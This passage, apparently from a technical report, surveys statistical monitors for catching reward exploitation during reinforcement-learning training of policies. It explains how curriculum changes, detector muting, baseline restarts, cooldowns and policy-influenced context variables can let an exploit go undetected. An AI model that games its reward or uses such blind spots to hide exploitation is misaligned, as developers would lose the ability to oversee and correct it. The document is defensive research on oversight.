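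For scores to be comparable, all runs should have observation windows of the same length, because a longer window allows more chance alarms. Runs without a planned change would need a matching dummy date. An alarm before onset should count as false even if the policy exploits the reward later. Experimenters should also set the detector's threshold on separate runs with neither factor, much as *What Changed?* calibrates detectors on streams without drift. They would need a fair number of runs, because even if 20 runs produced no false alarms, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 14%.

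A version that needs less computation would follow Pfahringer's approach and insert exploiting rollouts into the log of an honest run. Experimenters could then choose exactly when exploitation begins and create thousands of test cases from a few runs. But the inserted rollouts would not have affected the policy's training, so the log would not show how exploitation spreads. Gama and colleagues similarly warn that when a system's behaviour affects the data it later receives, replaying old data can't show how well a method would work in operation. A recorded run can still test a monitor that only raises alarms. But if developers respond to an alarm by repairing the grader or going back to a checkpoint, the rest of the recording no longer shows what would have happened.

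## Setting alarms around a scheduled change

If developers know when a planned change will happen, they can adjust the detector at that point to avoid a false alarm. They can switch it off, mute it for a while, restart its baseline, or give each stage of the run its own threshold. All four are simple to set up, but most can miss an exploit that begins at the change.

### Switching the detector off

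rlwatch, a small Python library that monitors training metrics and sends alerts by Slack or email, has a detector for slow drift in reward. According to rlwatch's *Reward mean drift* page, the detector counts how many steps in a row the average reward has moved in the same direction. By default it ignores the first 50 steps of training, then sends a warning if the reward moves the same way for 50 steps and by more than 0.1 in total.

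Most of rlwatch's detectors can send a "critical" alert as well as a warning, but this one only warns because, as the authors acknowledge, it "can't tell the difference" between exploitation and honest learning. rlwatch's *Playbook* tells users to read the model's outputs after a warning and to make the detector less sensitive if the outputs look good. If the curriculum is supposed to keep pushing the reward up, the authors advise disabling the detector.

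Switching a detector off requires no data and no knowledge of how large the change will be, but the detector then misses every exploit it would have caught, no matter when the exploit begins. Here the loss may be small, because the rule is hard to trigger on unsmoothed averages. In the invented run, with 512 rollouts per step, chance alone moves each step's average by about 0.05. Even if the policy went from failing every problem to passing every problem in 50 steps, the average would rise by only 0.06 per step. It would almost certainly fall on at least one step, which would reset the count.

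rlwatch also has a check on the variance of the reward, which would stay on. As rlwatch's *Reward hacking proxy* page explains, it measures a baseline variance over the first 20 steps after the warm-up and keeps it fixed. It warns when the variance exceeds three times the baseline. In the invented run, with its original 20% pass rate, doubling the bonus would quadruple the variance and set off the warning. An exploit that earns the original bonus could raise the variance to at most 1.56 times the baseline, so the check would respond to the planned change and miss the exploit.

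### Muting the detector for a set number of steps

Muting the alarm works for changes whose effects fade, such as the temporary drop in reward after a cut to the token budget. The developers need to know when the change happens and roughly how long its effects last. If the change shifts the average permanently, muting only delays the false alarm until the muting ends, unless the developers also restart the baseline.

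Suppose an exploit begins at the change in 1% of rollouts, and its share doubles every 20 steps. After t steps the share is

e(t) = 0.01 × 2^(t/20)

If the developers mute the detector for 100 steps, the share of exploiting rollouts doubles five times and reaches 32% before any alarm is possible. At 512 rollouts per step, the policy produces about 4,500 of them in that time. About half come in the last 20 steps, so even a slightly shorter window would prevent many of them. A 40-step window would end with the share at 4%, after about 440 exploiting rollouts.

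Muting the detector after each change works badly when changes are frequent. A curriculum that cuts the token budget every 100 steps would keep a detector with a 100-step window permanently silent. Shao and colleagues' system could change its rubrics at every step, so the detector would effectively be off. Developers also can't assume that exploits start at random times, since *SimHack* (2026) found that the order of training tasks affects when exploitation begins.

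A planned change can also mute a detector by accident. rlwatch's *Detectors* page describes a default cooldown of 100 steps, during which a detector can't repeat an alert of the same severity. If the change sets off a warning, the cooldown blocks the same detector from warning about an exploit that begins just afterwards. A critical alert could still fire, but the reward-drift detector doesn't issue critical alerts.

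### Restarting the baseline at the change

Developers can also discard the old baseline at the change and let the detector learn a new one. ADWIN does something similar after an alarm, but here the reset happens at a scheduled time. *CUSUM ARL* (2019) describes restarting a cumulative sum test with either fresh warm-up readings or the original ones. After a planned change, the original readings describe the old tasks or the old scoring, so developers usually need fresh ones, though these may already reflect an exploit.

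Huang and Veeravalli (2025), in *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability*, give a formula for how much clean data is enough. They study a detector that knows neither the old average nor the new one, and they assume that nothing changes during the first m observations. Their guarantee of prompt detection holds if

m = 16σ²β / Δ², rounded up

Here Δ is the size of the change in the average, and σ² describes the noise and is at most 1/4 for pass-or-fail results. The threshold β grows with the logarithm of the run's length. For a run of 1,000 steps with 512 rollouts each, and a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole run, β is about 87. Detecting a rise of 20 percentage points in the pass rate would take about 8,700 clean rollouts, or 17 steps. A rise of 5 points would take about 139,000, or 272 steps.

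These figures are conservative because they come from a worst-case guarantee, but they also assume independent observations. Other detectors need a clean period too. In *Sequential Change Detection in the Presence of Unknown Parameters*, Ross (2013) starts monitoring only after the 20th observation because earlier changes are so hard to detect. If each observation is the average of one training step, that leaves 20 unmonitored steps after every restart.

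A short clean period can also prevent detection. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) points out that when only a fixed number of observations precede a change, their share of the data shrinks as monitoring continues, so the detector's statistic eventually behaves as if all the data came from the new process. A detector that misses an exploit soon after a restart may therefore never catch it, however long it lasts.

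An exploit that begins at the restart distorts the new baseline more if it spreads quickly. In the doubling example, only about 1.4% of rollouts in the first 20 steps are exploiting, so a baseline fixed at that point would still make the later growth to 32% easy to see. But if the new grader has a flaw that rewards something the policy already does, and the exploit immediately works in, say, 35% of rollouts, that level would become part of the new baseline. A rolling baseline, which keeps updating, could hide the slow exploit as well. rlwatch's documentation warns that this kind of baseline "silently follows slow drift", and the library lets users freeze it.

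### A threshold for each stage

Developers who have already completed clean runs with the same schedule can use those runs to set a separate alarm threshold for each stage. For example, if the average reward in those runs stayed between 1.0 and 1.4 during a stage of mostly hard problems, an average above 1.4 in that stage would raise an alarm. The threshold doesn't depend on data from the current run, so it can catch an exploit that begins exactly at the change.

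If the threshold for a stage is the highest average seen in 19 clean runs, a twentieth clean run has about a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding it. With five stages, the chance of a false alarm during the run could be as high as one in four. Few developers could afford 19 full runs of a large model, and a smaller model used instead might learn at a different speed. Adaptive schedules make thresholds harder to set because the policy can enter the same stage at different levels of skill.

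This method misses exploitation that keeps the reward within the normal range. In the example, an average of 1.4 corresponds to a pass rate of 30%, so a policy that solves 20% of the problems could exploit the tests in another 10% of rollouts without triggering an alarm. The overall average can also hide an exploit confined to one type of task. Microsoft (2026) describes a similar problem in training runs for tool-using agents, where average reward and other overall measures stayed stable while instability grew in contexts that involved tools. If the earlier runs contained an undetected exploit, the threshold would also allow for it.

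The table shows how each remedy would handle two exploits that begin at the change and earn the bonus for passing.

| Remedy | Exploit in 35% of rollouts immediately | Exploit in 1% of rollouts, doubling every 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Switch the detector off | Missed | Missed |
| Mute it for 100 steps | No alarm for 100 steps | No alarm until the share reaches 32% |
| Restart it, with the baseline fixed after 20 steps | Missed | Caught as it grows |
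| Use a threshold from clean runs | Caught | Caught once the reward leaves the normal range |

### Why textbook false-alarm rates fail

With any of these remedies except switching the detector off, developers need to know how often it will raise an alarm by chance. A common textbook limit allows about one false alarm in 370 observations, assuming the observations are independent. Grouped rollouts violate that assumption, which makes the figure unreliable, as it does DDM's thresholds. Averages from neighbouring steps can also be correlated, because the policy changes only a little between them and the curriculum may repeat tasks.

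*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends that tests of language models calculate the standard error from groups of related questions, such as those about the same passage of text. In the invented run, with groups of eight, 512 rollouts give only as much information about the pass rate as 186 independent ones would.

Correlation over time has a similar effect. *Detecting A Single Change-point* (2022) shows that ignoring it inflates the variance of a cumulative sum statistic by a factor of about

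1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …)

where ρₕ is the correlation between observations h steps apart. If the correlation is 0.5 at one step and halves with each further step, the factor is 3. A simple test of the average with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% would then have a real rate of about 26%.

Correlation between successive observations can make false alarms more or less frequent than intended, depending on how the variance is estimated. In *The Effect of Autocorrelation on the Hotelling T2 Control Chart*, Vanhatalo and Kulahci (2015) simulated correlated data with the limit set for one false alarm in 370 observations. When they estimated the variance from differences between successive observations, positive correlation made those differences small and the estimate too low, which can make false alarms much more frequent. When they used the ordinary sample variance, false alarms were rarer than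 intended, but they expected the chart to be worse at detecting real shifts.

Repeated testing is a separate problem, because each test is another chance for a false alarm. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, recount a well-known calculation from medical trials, in which testing the accumulating data ten times at the 5% level gives a false-positive rate of nearly 20%. Keeping the overall rate at 5% requires a threshold of 1.07% for each test. Dividing 5% by the number of tests would give 0.5%, which is stricter than necessary because successive tests share most of their data.

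A training monitor may run thousands of tests. Huang and Veeravalli note that a cumulative sum test with a constant threshold will eventually raise a false alarm. They raise the threshold with the logarithm of the number of observations, which keeps the total false-alarm probability below a chosen limit. Restarting the detector at each planned change would apply that limit to each stage separately. With a 5% limit per stage and ten stages, the chance of at least one false alarm could reach about 40%.

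### A test built for correlated rewards

*Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg and Mannor, 2021) presents a test that handles both correlation and repeated testing. The test monitors an agent for falling reward after training has ended. The agent works in episodes, each a complete attempt at a task with a reward at every time step. Rewards within an episode can depend on each other and vary in noisiness, but the method assumes that episodes are independent and follow the same distribution.

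The method starts with a reference set of episodes recorded while the agent was known to be working properly. From these it estimates the covariance matrix Σ, which contains the variance of the reward at each time step and how the rewards at different steps vary together. The test then calculates a weighted sum of new rewards X:

s = W · X, where W = 1ᵀΣ⁻¹

The weight of each time step is the sum of the corresponding column of the inverse matrix. If the steps are independent, the weight is one divided by that step's variance, so noisy steps count for less. The test raises an alarm when s falls below a threshold.

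Suppose an episode has two independent steps, with reward variances of 1 and 100, and the reward at both falls by 1. The plain average falls by 0.2 of its standard deviation, while the weighted sum falls by a full standard deviation, which makes the drop about five times easier to detect. Greenberg and Mannor prove that their test is the most powerful possible if the rewards are normally distributed and fall equally at every step. If the rewards aren't normally distributed, the test does at least as well as the plain average, given enough episodes.

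The threshold comes from a bootstrap, a method that resamples recorded data to simulate what chance can produce:

1. Draw whole episodes at random from the reference set, allowing repeats, and join them into a simulated run.
2. Apply every test that the monitor would apply during a real run, and record the smallest p-value. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as low if nothing has changed.
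3. Repeat this many times.
4. For a 5% false-alarm rate, set the threshold so that 5% of the simulated runs have a smallest p-value below it.

Drawing whole episodes preserves the correlations within them, and simulating the entire sequence of tests accounts for repeated testing. In HalfCheetah, a simulation in which a two-dimensional cheetah must run as fast as possible, each monitored run lasted 50 episodes. The monitor tested the rewards 40 times per episode, each time over both a short and a long stretch of recent episodes, for a total of 4,000 tests per run. Only about 5% of runs without a change produced a false alarm, as intended.

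Greenberg and Mannor then made the agents' conditions worse, for example by increasing the cost of movement. They compared their tests with the plain average, a cumulative sum test and Hotelling's test, a standard test for changes in several variables at once. With a higher movement cost, their tests detected the problem in every run in all three simulated environments, usually within a few episodes. The standard tests had very poor detection rates. In Pendulum, where the agent must keep a pole upright, the plain average missed even a tripling of the movement cost.

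The weighted test was less reliable when rewards rose slightly at the steps it weighted most but fell at others, as happened with a longer pole. Running a version of it alongside the standard tests worked better in this case and lost only a little power elsewhere. The main experiments used 3,000 to 10,000 reference episodes, but 300 were enough to set a reliable false-alarm rate in HalfCheetah.

The method requires a policy that is no longer being trained. Greenberg's intended sequence is to train the agent, freeze it, test it and then put it into production. During training, each update changes the policy, so the reference set soon becomes outdated. Like DDM, the test detects only worse results, so it misses exploits that raise the reward. Greenberg and Mannor say it could easily be modified to detect any change, but it would then also respond to honest learning.

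A planned move to harder tasks would also set off the test, so the bootstrap may be more useful than the test itself. Developers could take a stable stretch of training, resample whole groups of rollouts on the same task, and use the samples to set an alarm threshold that accounts for correlation within groups and for repeated tests. Greenberg and Mannor did not try this, and the threshold would be valid only while the policy, tasks and scoring stayed roughly the same.

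## Testing for change that the schedule does not explain

Muting or restarting a detector makes it miss every change for a while, planned or not. Developers can instead calculate how a planned change should affect the results and test only for any difference beyond that. This works best when the plan changes the task mix, because the log already contains the policy's results on each type of task.

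### What the new mix should produce

Suppose a policy passes 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones. When 80% of the tasks are easy, its overall pass rate is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. If the curriculum then cuts the easy share to 20% and the policy stays the same, the pass rate should fall to 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42.

Now suppose the logged pass rate is 0.60. The average has dropped 18 points, but it is still 18 points higher than the new mix predicts. If easy tasks still pass at 0.9, hard tasks must now pass at (0.60 − 0.18) / 0.8 = 0.525. Even if the policy passed every easy task, hard tasks would have to pass at 0.5. So the policy's results on hard tasks have improved a lot, through either learning or exploitation, even though the average fell.

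The general formula for the expected pass rate is

expected rate = Σₖ qₖ rₖ

where qₖ is the new share of task type k and rₖ is the pass rate on that type before the change. The developers set qₖ, but they have to estimate rₖ from data. A baseline of 1,000 rollouts under the old mix contains only about 200 hard ones, so the estimate of 0.3 has a standard error of about 3 points. That makes the expected rate of 0.42 uncertain by about 2.6 points, which is small compared with a gap of 18.

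### Risk-adjusted charts from surgery

Hospitals have a similar problem when they monitor surgeons, because a surgeon who takes sicker patients will have more deaths. *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts* (Steiner, Cook and colleagues, 2000) adapts the cumulative sum test so that the score for each patient's outcome depends on how likely that outcome was before the operation.

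Let pₜ be the predicted probability that patient t dies. The chart tests whether the odds of death, pₜ / (1 − pₜ), have been multiplied by some factor R, often 2. Each patient's score is the logarithm of how much more likely the outcome would be if the odds had changed:

Wₜ = log( R / (1 − pₜ + R pₜ) ) if the patient dies

Wₜ = log( 1 / (1 − pₜ + R pₜ) ) if the patient survives

As in an ordinary cumulative sum test, the total never goes below zero, and the chart raises an alarm when it reaches a threshold h. With R = 2, the death of a patient with a 2.5% risk adds 0.67 to the total, compared with 0.26 for a patient with a risk of about 54%.

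Steiner and colleagues used records of 6,994 heart operations at one British centre. They fitted a risk model to the first two years and ran the charts on the next five. Trainee surgeons lost 2.5% of their patients, compared with 6.6% for the whole centre, and an unadjusted chart raised an alarm for unusually good performance. But trainees got the more straightforward cases, and a senior surgeon took over if serious difficulties arose. The risk-adjusted chart raised no alarm. For one experienced surgeon, the unadjusted chart raised an alarm for too many deaths, but the risk-adjusted chart did not.

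These two cases show that adjustment can remove alarms caused by the mix of patients. They don't show that the chart would detect a surgeon who really became worse, since neither apparently had. The evidence that it would comes from a calculation, with the threshold set for one false alarm every 9,600 patients on average. The chart would take an average of 215 patients to detect a doubling of the odds of death, compared with 485 for a chart that added up actual minus expected deaths.

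In a training run, a monitor looking for exploitation could count a pass as the event and use the baseline pass rate for each task type as pₜ. With R = 2, the scores in the example would be:

| Task and result | Expected pass rate | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, passed | 0.9 | +0.05 |
| Easy, failed | 0.9 | −0.64 |
| Hard, passed | 0.3 | +0.43 |
| Hard, failed | 0.3 | −0.26 |

After the move to 20% easy tasks, the average score is about −0.05 per rollout if the policy hasn't changed, so the sum stays near zero. If the pass rate on hard tasks is 0.525, the average score is about +0.08. With a threshold of 15, the alarm comes after about 190 rollouts, less than half of a 512-rollout step. A pair of unadjusted charts, set to an expected pass rate of 0.78 for every task, would instead raise an alarm for falling performance.

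A threshold of 15 should make false alarms rare. If observations are independent and the expected rates are correct, charts of this kind average at least eʰ observations between false alarms, where h is the threshold. For a threshold of 15, that is over 3 million rollouts, or about 6,400 steps. Rollouts grouped by task aren't independent, so the real figure would be lower. A separate expected rate for each task would reduce the problem, provided the baseline has enough attempts at each one.

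Keeping the sum from going below zero also matters. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, compare the risk-adjusted chart with a popular alternative that plots expected minus actual deaths without that limit. On the alternative chart, a surgeon can build up "credit" during a good period, and later deaths must use up that credit before the chart raises an alarm. In one simulated scenario, six patients in a row died shortly before patient 100. By then the risk-adjusted chart was past its threshold every time, while the alternative was past its threshold only 32% of the time. A policy that did slightly worse than expected for a few hundred steps would build up the same kind of credit, which could hide an exploit that began later.

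### Context-aware drift detection

A risk-adjusted chart needs a model that predicts one number for each rollout. Cobb and Van Looveren (2022), in *Context-Aware Drift Detection*, present a more general test that compares whole distributions, so it could also be used on response lengths or numerical representations of the text. The user names a context variable, such as time of day or task type, whose distribution may change without causing an alarm. Their test has three requirements:

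- It should ignore any change in the data that a change in the context explains.
- It should detect changes that the context doesn't explain.
- It should give priority to contexts that are common in the new data.

The test's null hypothesis is that, for every context in the new data, old and new observations have the same distribution. To measure departures from this, the method estimates a distance U(c) between the old and new distributions in context c, then averages it over a held-out sample of n contexts from the new data:

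t = (1/n) Σᵢ U(cᵢ)

Cobb and Van Looveren use a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the similarity of observations within each group to their similarity across the two groups. For pass-or-fail results, a simple version is the squared difference between the two pass rates. In the task-mix example, U is 0 for easy tasks and (0.525 − 0.3)² ≈ 0.051 for hard ones. Hard tasks make up 80% of the new data, so t is about 0.04. If only the mix had changed, t would be 0 apart from noise.

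To judge whether t is larger than noise would produce, the method first estimates the propensity score e(c), the probability that an observation with context c is new. It then randomly relabels each observation as new with probability e(c), or otherwise as old, and recalculates t. It repeats this many times, and the p-value is the share of simulated statistics that exceed the real one. With 1,000 rollouts from before the change and 1,000 from after, 20% of the easy rollouts are new and 80% of the hard ones are. Relabeling with these probabilities gives each simulated data set roughly the same difference in mix as the real one. Statisticians often shuffle the "old" and "new" labels without regard to context, but here that would also remove the planned change in the mix.

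The method requires two assumptions from causal inference. Unconfoundedness means that, among observations with the same context, nothing else that affects the results also affects whether an observation is old or new. Overlap means that any context in the new data also had some chance of appearing in the old data. The reverse isn't necessary, so a curriculum can drop a task type without violating this assumption.

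Cobb and Van Looveren first checked for false alarms by changing only the context and running the test 100 times. A well-calibrated test should produce p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. They measured the largest gap between the actual and ideal cumulative distributions, which would usually be between about 0.05 and 0.15 by chance alone. The context-aware test had gaps of 0.06 to 0.10. When the range of contexts became much narrower, an ordinary test that ignored context had a gap of 1.00, the largest possible. Nearly all its p-values were close to zero, so it would have raised a false alarm almost every time.

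The experiment most like a change in task mix used data from two clusters and varied the share of each. The comparison method removed old observations until the old contexts roughly matched the new ones, then ran an ordinary test. Its calibration gaps were 0.28 to 0.38, compared with 0.09 to 0.15 for the context-aware test.

Cobb and Van Looveren also shifted the centre of one cluster by 0.6 standard deviations. With 1,024 observations, the context-aware test ranked a run with a real shift above a run with only a permitted change 91% of the time, compared with 88% for the other method. Detection therefore improved only modestly, and the main benefit was fewer false alarms. They had to infer which cluster each observation came from. A training log normally records the task type, which should make the test easier.

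The context-aware test can also help when a change affects only part of the data. One experiment used photographs in six broad classes, with an image classifier's predictions as the context. When the kind of image changed in one class, the context-aware test scored 95% on the same ranking measure with 1,024 samples, and the ordinary test scored 65%. When all six classes changed, both reached 100%. An exploit that works on only one type of task would resemble the change in one class.

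Monitoring performance directly would not fully avoid these problems. Cobb and Van Looveren (2022) point out in *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* that performance can also vary for expected reasons, as when an image classifier is less accurate at night. They write that there is little work on letting users specify which changes a detector should ignore.

### WATCH and betting against the expected pattern

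*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for continual monitoring. It gives every new observation a p-value and combines these to limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. It can also weight old data to match a changed mix of inputs.

The basic version, without weights, starts with a score v that measures how unusual an observation is, often the size of a model's prediction error. The conformal p-value is the share of observations, including the new one, whose scores are higher than the new one's, with ties broken at random. If nothing has changed, the new score is equally likely to have any rank, so the p-values are evenly spread between 0 and 1. The weighted version replaces equal shares with weights that add up to 1:

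p = Σᵢ wᵢ ( 1[vᵢ > v_new] + u · 1[vᵢ = v_new] )

Each bracketed condition counts as 1 if true and 0 otherwise, and u is a random number between 0 and 1. The weight wᵢ is proportional to the current frequency of that kind of input divided by its earlier frequency.

In the task-mix example, easy tasks in the baseline get a relative weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and hard tasks get 0.8/0.2 = 4. If the monitor uses the reward as the score, the weighted baseline pass rate is 0.42, which is the rate the new mix should produce if the policy hasn't changed. In that case, the p-values average 0.5. If the pass rate on the new mix is 0.60 instead, they average about 0.41. Without weights, the planned change alone would move the average to 0.68 and eventually set off an alarm.

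WATCH accumulates evidence through imaginary bets. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it after each observation by

1 + ε(p − 0.5)

where ε is −1 for a bet on low p-values, 1 for a bet on high ones, and 0 for no bet. If the p-values are independent and evenly spread, the expected multiplier is always 1, so no strategy can make money on average. A process with this property is a martingale. A theorem called Ville's inequality then gives

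P(wealth ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c

An alarm threshold of 100 therefore limits the chance of a false alarm to 1%, however long the monitor runs. In the example, a bettor who always chose ε = −1 from the change onward would reach 100 after about 100 rollouts. Prinster and colleagues spread the money over several bets because the direction of a change is unknown in advance.

That guarantee can require a lot of evidence for each alarm. WATCH also has a version that adds up evidence over possible starting points for the change. This version usually detects changes sooner, but with a threshold of c, it guarantees only that the average time to a false alarm is at least c observations.

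### How WATCH attributes a change

WATCH runs a second martingale on the inputs alone. When that one detects a shift, the main martingale starts estimating weights from recent inputs. The two together suggest a cause:

| Martingale on inputs | Main martingale | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Detects a change | No alarm | Mild input shift, which the weights handle |
| Detects a change | Alarm | Input shift too extreme for the weights |
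| Detects nothing | Alarm | Concept shift, a change in how outcomes depend on inputs |

In a test on medical spending data, Prinster and colleagues changed the mix of patients after 500 observations without making the model's predictions less reliable. Averaged over 200 runs, the ordinary martingale raised an alarm and the weighted one didn't. In tests with artificially brightened photographs, the weighted martingale raised an alarm only at the most severe level of brightening, not at mild or moderate levels. Weighting barely slowed detection of a concept shift in the medical data, which took an average of 116 observations with the weighted martingale and 115 with the ordinary one.

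The diagnosis would be less useful if an exploit began at the same time as a planned change in task mix. The martingale on inputs would detect the new mix, and the main one would detect the exploit. Under the rules in the table, WATCH would attribute the alarm to an extreme input shift. Developers could avoid this by calculating the weights from the curriculum instead of estimating them, because if those weights are right, the alarm can't be due to the new mix.

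The false-alarm guarantee also depends on an assumption that the first four versions of the paper omitted. The proof requires independent p-values, but Prinster and colleagues found a sequence of three observations in which each p-value is evenly spread and the third depends on the second. They found this gap while using the AI model Claude Opus 5 to review the theory. The corrected theorem adds a condition called bag sufficiency, under which the next observation may depend on which values came before but not on their order. The correction doesn't affect their experiments, which tested a hypothesis that meets this condition.

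A training run generally won't meet this condition. A curriculum that moves to harder tasks when enough of the latest 100 rollouts pass depends on order, since the same passes spread over the whole run might not trigger the move. The policy also depends on order, because each update starts from the parameters the previous one produced. The 1/c bound may still hold approximately, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) examines a closely related case, in which a model that adapts during use also produces the scores used to monitor it.

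### New data in the baseline

Ordinary conformal martingales rank each new score against all the scores seen so far. After a change, the new scores gradually join the comparison group and start to look normal. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, call this test-time contamination. A continuing exploit would come to look normal, as it does in ADWIN's window.

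A remedy that they credit to Shaer and colleagues compares every new score with a fixed reference set. The reference set is finite, so its estimate of the normal distribution is slightly wrong, and a bettor could make money from the error even if nothing had changed. The method therefore charges a penalty for every bet:

multiplier = 1 + κ( η(p − ½) − |η| ε )

Here p is the new score's rank in the reference set, from 0 to 1, and η is the size and direction of the bet. The constant κ keeps the multiplier from going below zero. The penalty rate ε is a margin for error in the reference set, not the bet from WATCH. Its simplest form is √(ln(2/δ) / 2n), where n is the number of reference observations and δ is the accepted chance that the margin is too small. With 1,000 observations and δ = 0.05, ε is 0.043, so p has to average more than 0.543 or less than 0.457 before the bettor can expect to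 profit.

Because of that margin, the detector can take much longer to detect a change when the reference set is small. Suppose developers run it on hard tasks alone and add a little random noise to the rewards to break ties. A rise in the pass rate from 0.3 to 0.525 moves the average p from 0.5 to about 0.61. With only 200 hard rollouts in the reference set, the margin is 0.096, which leaves an expected profit of about 0.016 for a full-sized bet. With 1,000 rollouts, the expected profit is 0.07. The guaranteed limit on the detection delay scales with the inverse square of that profit, so it is about 20 times longer with 200 reference rollouts than with 1,000.

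A bettor also loses wealth while nothing is wrong. In the task-mix example, a bettor who always chose ε = −1 would lose about 4.5% of its wealth per rollout while the pass rate stayed at the expected 0.42. After one normal step of 512 rollouts, it would need about 500 rollouts from the exploiting stage to recover its starting wealth. Real strategies adapt their bets, but Liu and colleagues found that an earlier detector with a fixed reference set still detected shifts more slowly after a long normal period. On simulated data, its median delay rose from 24 observations for an immediate shift to 216 for a shift after 4,000 normal observations.

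Their solution divides the initial money among many bettors, each of whom starts at a different observation and keeps its share as cash until then. One bettor always starts just after the change, so it has lost no money before the change. The detection delay therefore grows only logarithmically with the time before the change, and they prove that no detector with the same kind of false-alarm guarantee can do fundamentally better. In a test with 8,000 clean photographs followed by corrupted ones, the new detector's median delay was 51 images, compared with 245 for the earlier one.

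The method doesn't adjust for context, so developers would need a separate detector for each task type, each with a stricter threshold to keep the overall false-alarm rate the same. Its theory also covers only a single shift to a new fixed distribution, not an exploit that spreads gradually, although the experiments did include gradual changes.

### Testing for harm instead of change

Some unexpected changes don't matter. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that a monitor should raise an alarm only if a model's performance gets worse by more than a stated tolerance. They compare the average loss before and after deployment. The null hypothesis is

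new loss ≤ old loss + tolerance

The method calculates an upper confidence limit for the old loss and a lower one for the new loss, and updates the lower limit as data arrive. It raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit by more than the tolerance. The lower limit is valid at all times simultaneously, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level. This holds even if the data keep drifting, provided that observations are independent and the loss is bounded.

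Podkopaev and Ramdas tested this on an image classifier with a tolerance of ten percentage points of error. Of the distortions they applied to handwritten digits, only shifting and warping the image was consistently harmful. This distortion looks mild to a person, so visible change was a poor guide to harm. In a second test, they added fog to photographs, and only the densest of three fog levels consistently caused an alarm.

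In experiments by Prinster and colleagues, detecting harm took longer than detecting change. With the tolerance set to zero, the test for harm took an average of 537 observations to detect a concept shift in the medical data, compared with 116 for WATCH. The difference was similar on two other datasets. However, an alarm from the test for harm shows that performance has become worse, which an alarm from WATCH does not.

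The choice of loss matters even more in a training run. If the loss is failure under the training reward, the method misses successful exploits, as DDM does, because they reduce the loss. A loss based on a reference reward could work, but the move from easy to hard tasks would by itself raise the failure rate from 0.22 to 0.58, so the developers would have to compare the measured failure rate with 0.58. Even then, the method would miss an exploit that the policy uses only on tasks it would otherwise have failed, because the share of tasks the policy really solves would stay the same.

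A better loss might be 1 when a rollout passes the training grader but fails a reference reward that the policy can't exploit, and 0 otherwise. If the whole rise on hard tasks from 0.3 to 0.525 came from exploitation, this loss would average 0.18. A planned move to harder tasks would not necessarily affect it. The reference reward takes the place of the true labels that Podkopaev and Ramdas require to calculate the loss.

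The method would still be slow to detect exploits that begin late, because when the data drift, it tests the average loss since monitoring began. If an exploit began appearing in 18% of rollouts after 10,000 clean ones, it would take about 3,850 more rollouts to push that average above a tolerance of 5%. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe how to avoid this delay by starting a new test at every observation. Like the second version of WATCH, this approach limits how often false alarms occur on average, but not the chance of ever having one.

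### Stages with no baseline

The experiments on these methods used surgical records, simulated data, tables and images. None monitored a policy during training, so we have to infer from the methods' assumptions how they would behave in a training run.

A new type of task violates the overlap assumption. Suppose the curriculum adds olympiad problems that the policy has never attempted. The log has no pass rate for them, every olympiad rollout has a propensity score of 1, and computing the weight for WATCH would require dividing by zero. A context-aware test could still compare the easy and hard tasks, but it would provide no evidence about the new ones, where an exploit might raise reward the most.

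The problem is milder when the baseline has a few hard rollouts rather than none. If there are only 10, not 200, the standard error of their pass rate is about 14 points instead of 3. When hard tasks become 80% of the mix, the expected average is then uncertain by almost 12 points, so the 18-point gap in the example would be only weak evidence of a change that the schedule does not explain.

Developers could fill the gap by having the policy attempt some of the new tasks before training on them. If the attempts were independent, about 500 would estimate a pass rate of 0.3 with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The pass rate is a reliable baseline only if the policy hasn't already learned an exploit that works on the new tasks, so someone would have to check a sample of the attempts by hand or with a reference reward.

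Using the reward version as the context doesn't work for a new version, because all the old rollouts have one value and all the new ones have another. Collecting more data from the two periods wouldn't create any overlap, so the developers would have to score some of the same outputs under both versions.

### Contexts that the policy can influence

These methods don't flag changes that the context explains, so exploitation can go undetected if the policy can change the context. Suppose the monitor records whether each rollout replaced the test function and treats this as context. Before the change, 1% of rollouts do so and all of them pass. Later, 40% do so and all still pass. The pass rate given the context hasn't changed, so the test raises no alarm even though exploitation is 40 times as common. Response length and the number of tool calls could cause the same problem if an exploit affects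 them.

Steiner and colleagues warn of a similar problem in surgery. The standard risk score leaves out some real risks, such as lung disease, partly because surgeons judge them subjectively. If it included these risks, a surgeon could exaggerate them, even without meaning to, and always seem to perform better than predicted.

Difficulty labels can hide an exploit when a curriculum bases them on how often the policy has recently passed each task, as some do. If an exploit raises the pass rate on a set of hard tasks to 0.9, the system will relabel them as easy. The pass rate is then still 0.9 for easy tasks and 0.3 for hard ones, so the rise in the overall pass rate looks like the result of a larger share of easy tasks. Labels that the developers fix before the run avoid this problem even under an adaptive curriculum, because the policy's results may affect which tasks it gets next but not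 how those tasks are labeled.

Leaving something out of the context can cause false alarms instead. Suppose half the hard tasks in the baseline are algebra problems, of which the policy passes 50%, and half are geometry problems, of which it passes 10%. Its pass rate on hard tasks is then 30%. If three quarters of the hard tasks in the next stage are algebra, the same policy will pass 40% of them. A monitor that records difficulty but not subject will show an unexplained improvement of 10 points.

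### Learning is unexplained change too

Even with the right context and plenty of data, these tests would raise alarms in any successful run. If the policy learns to solve hard problems and its pass rate on them rises from 0.3 to 0.525, the pass rate given the task type has changed in a way the schedule doesn't explain. A fixed expectation is reasonable for surgeons and deployed classifiers, whose performance is supposed to stay about the same from month to month, but it soon goes out of date for a policy in training.

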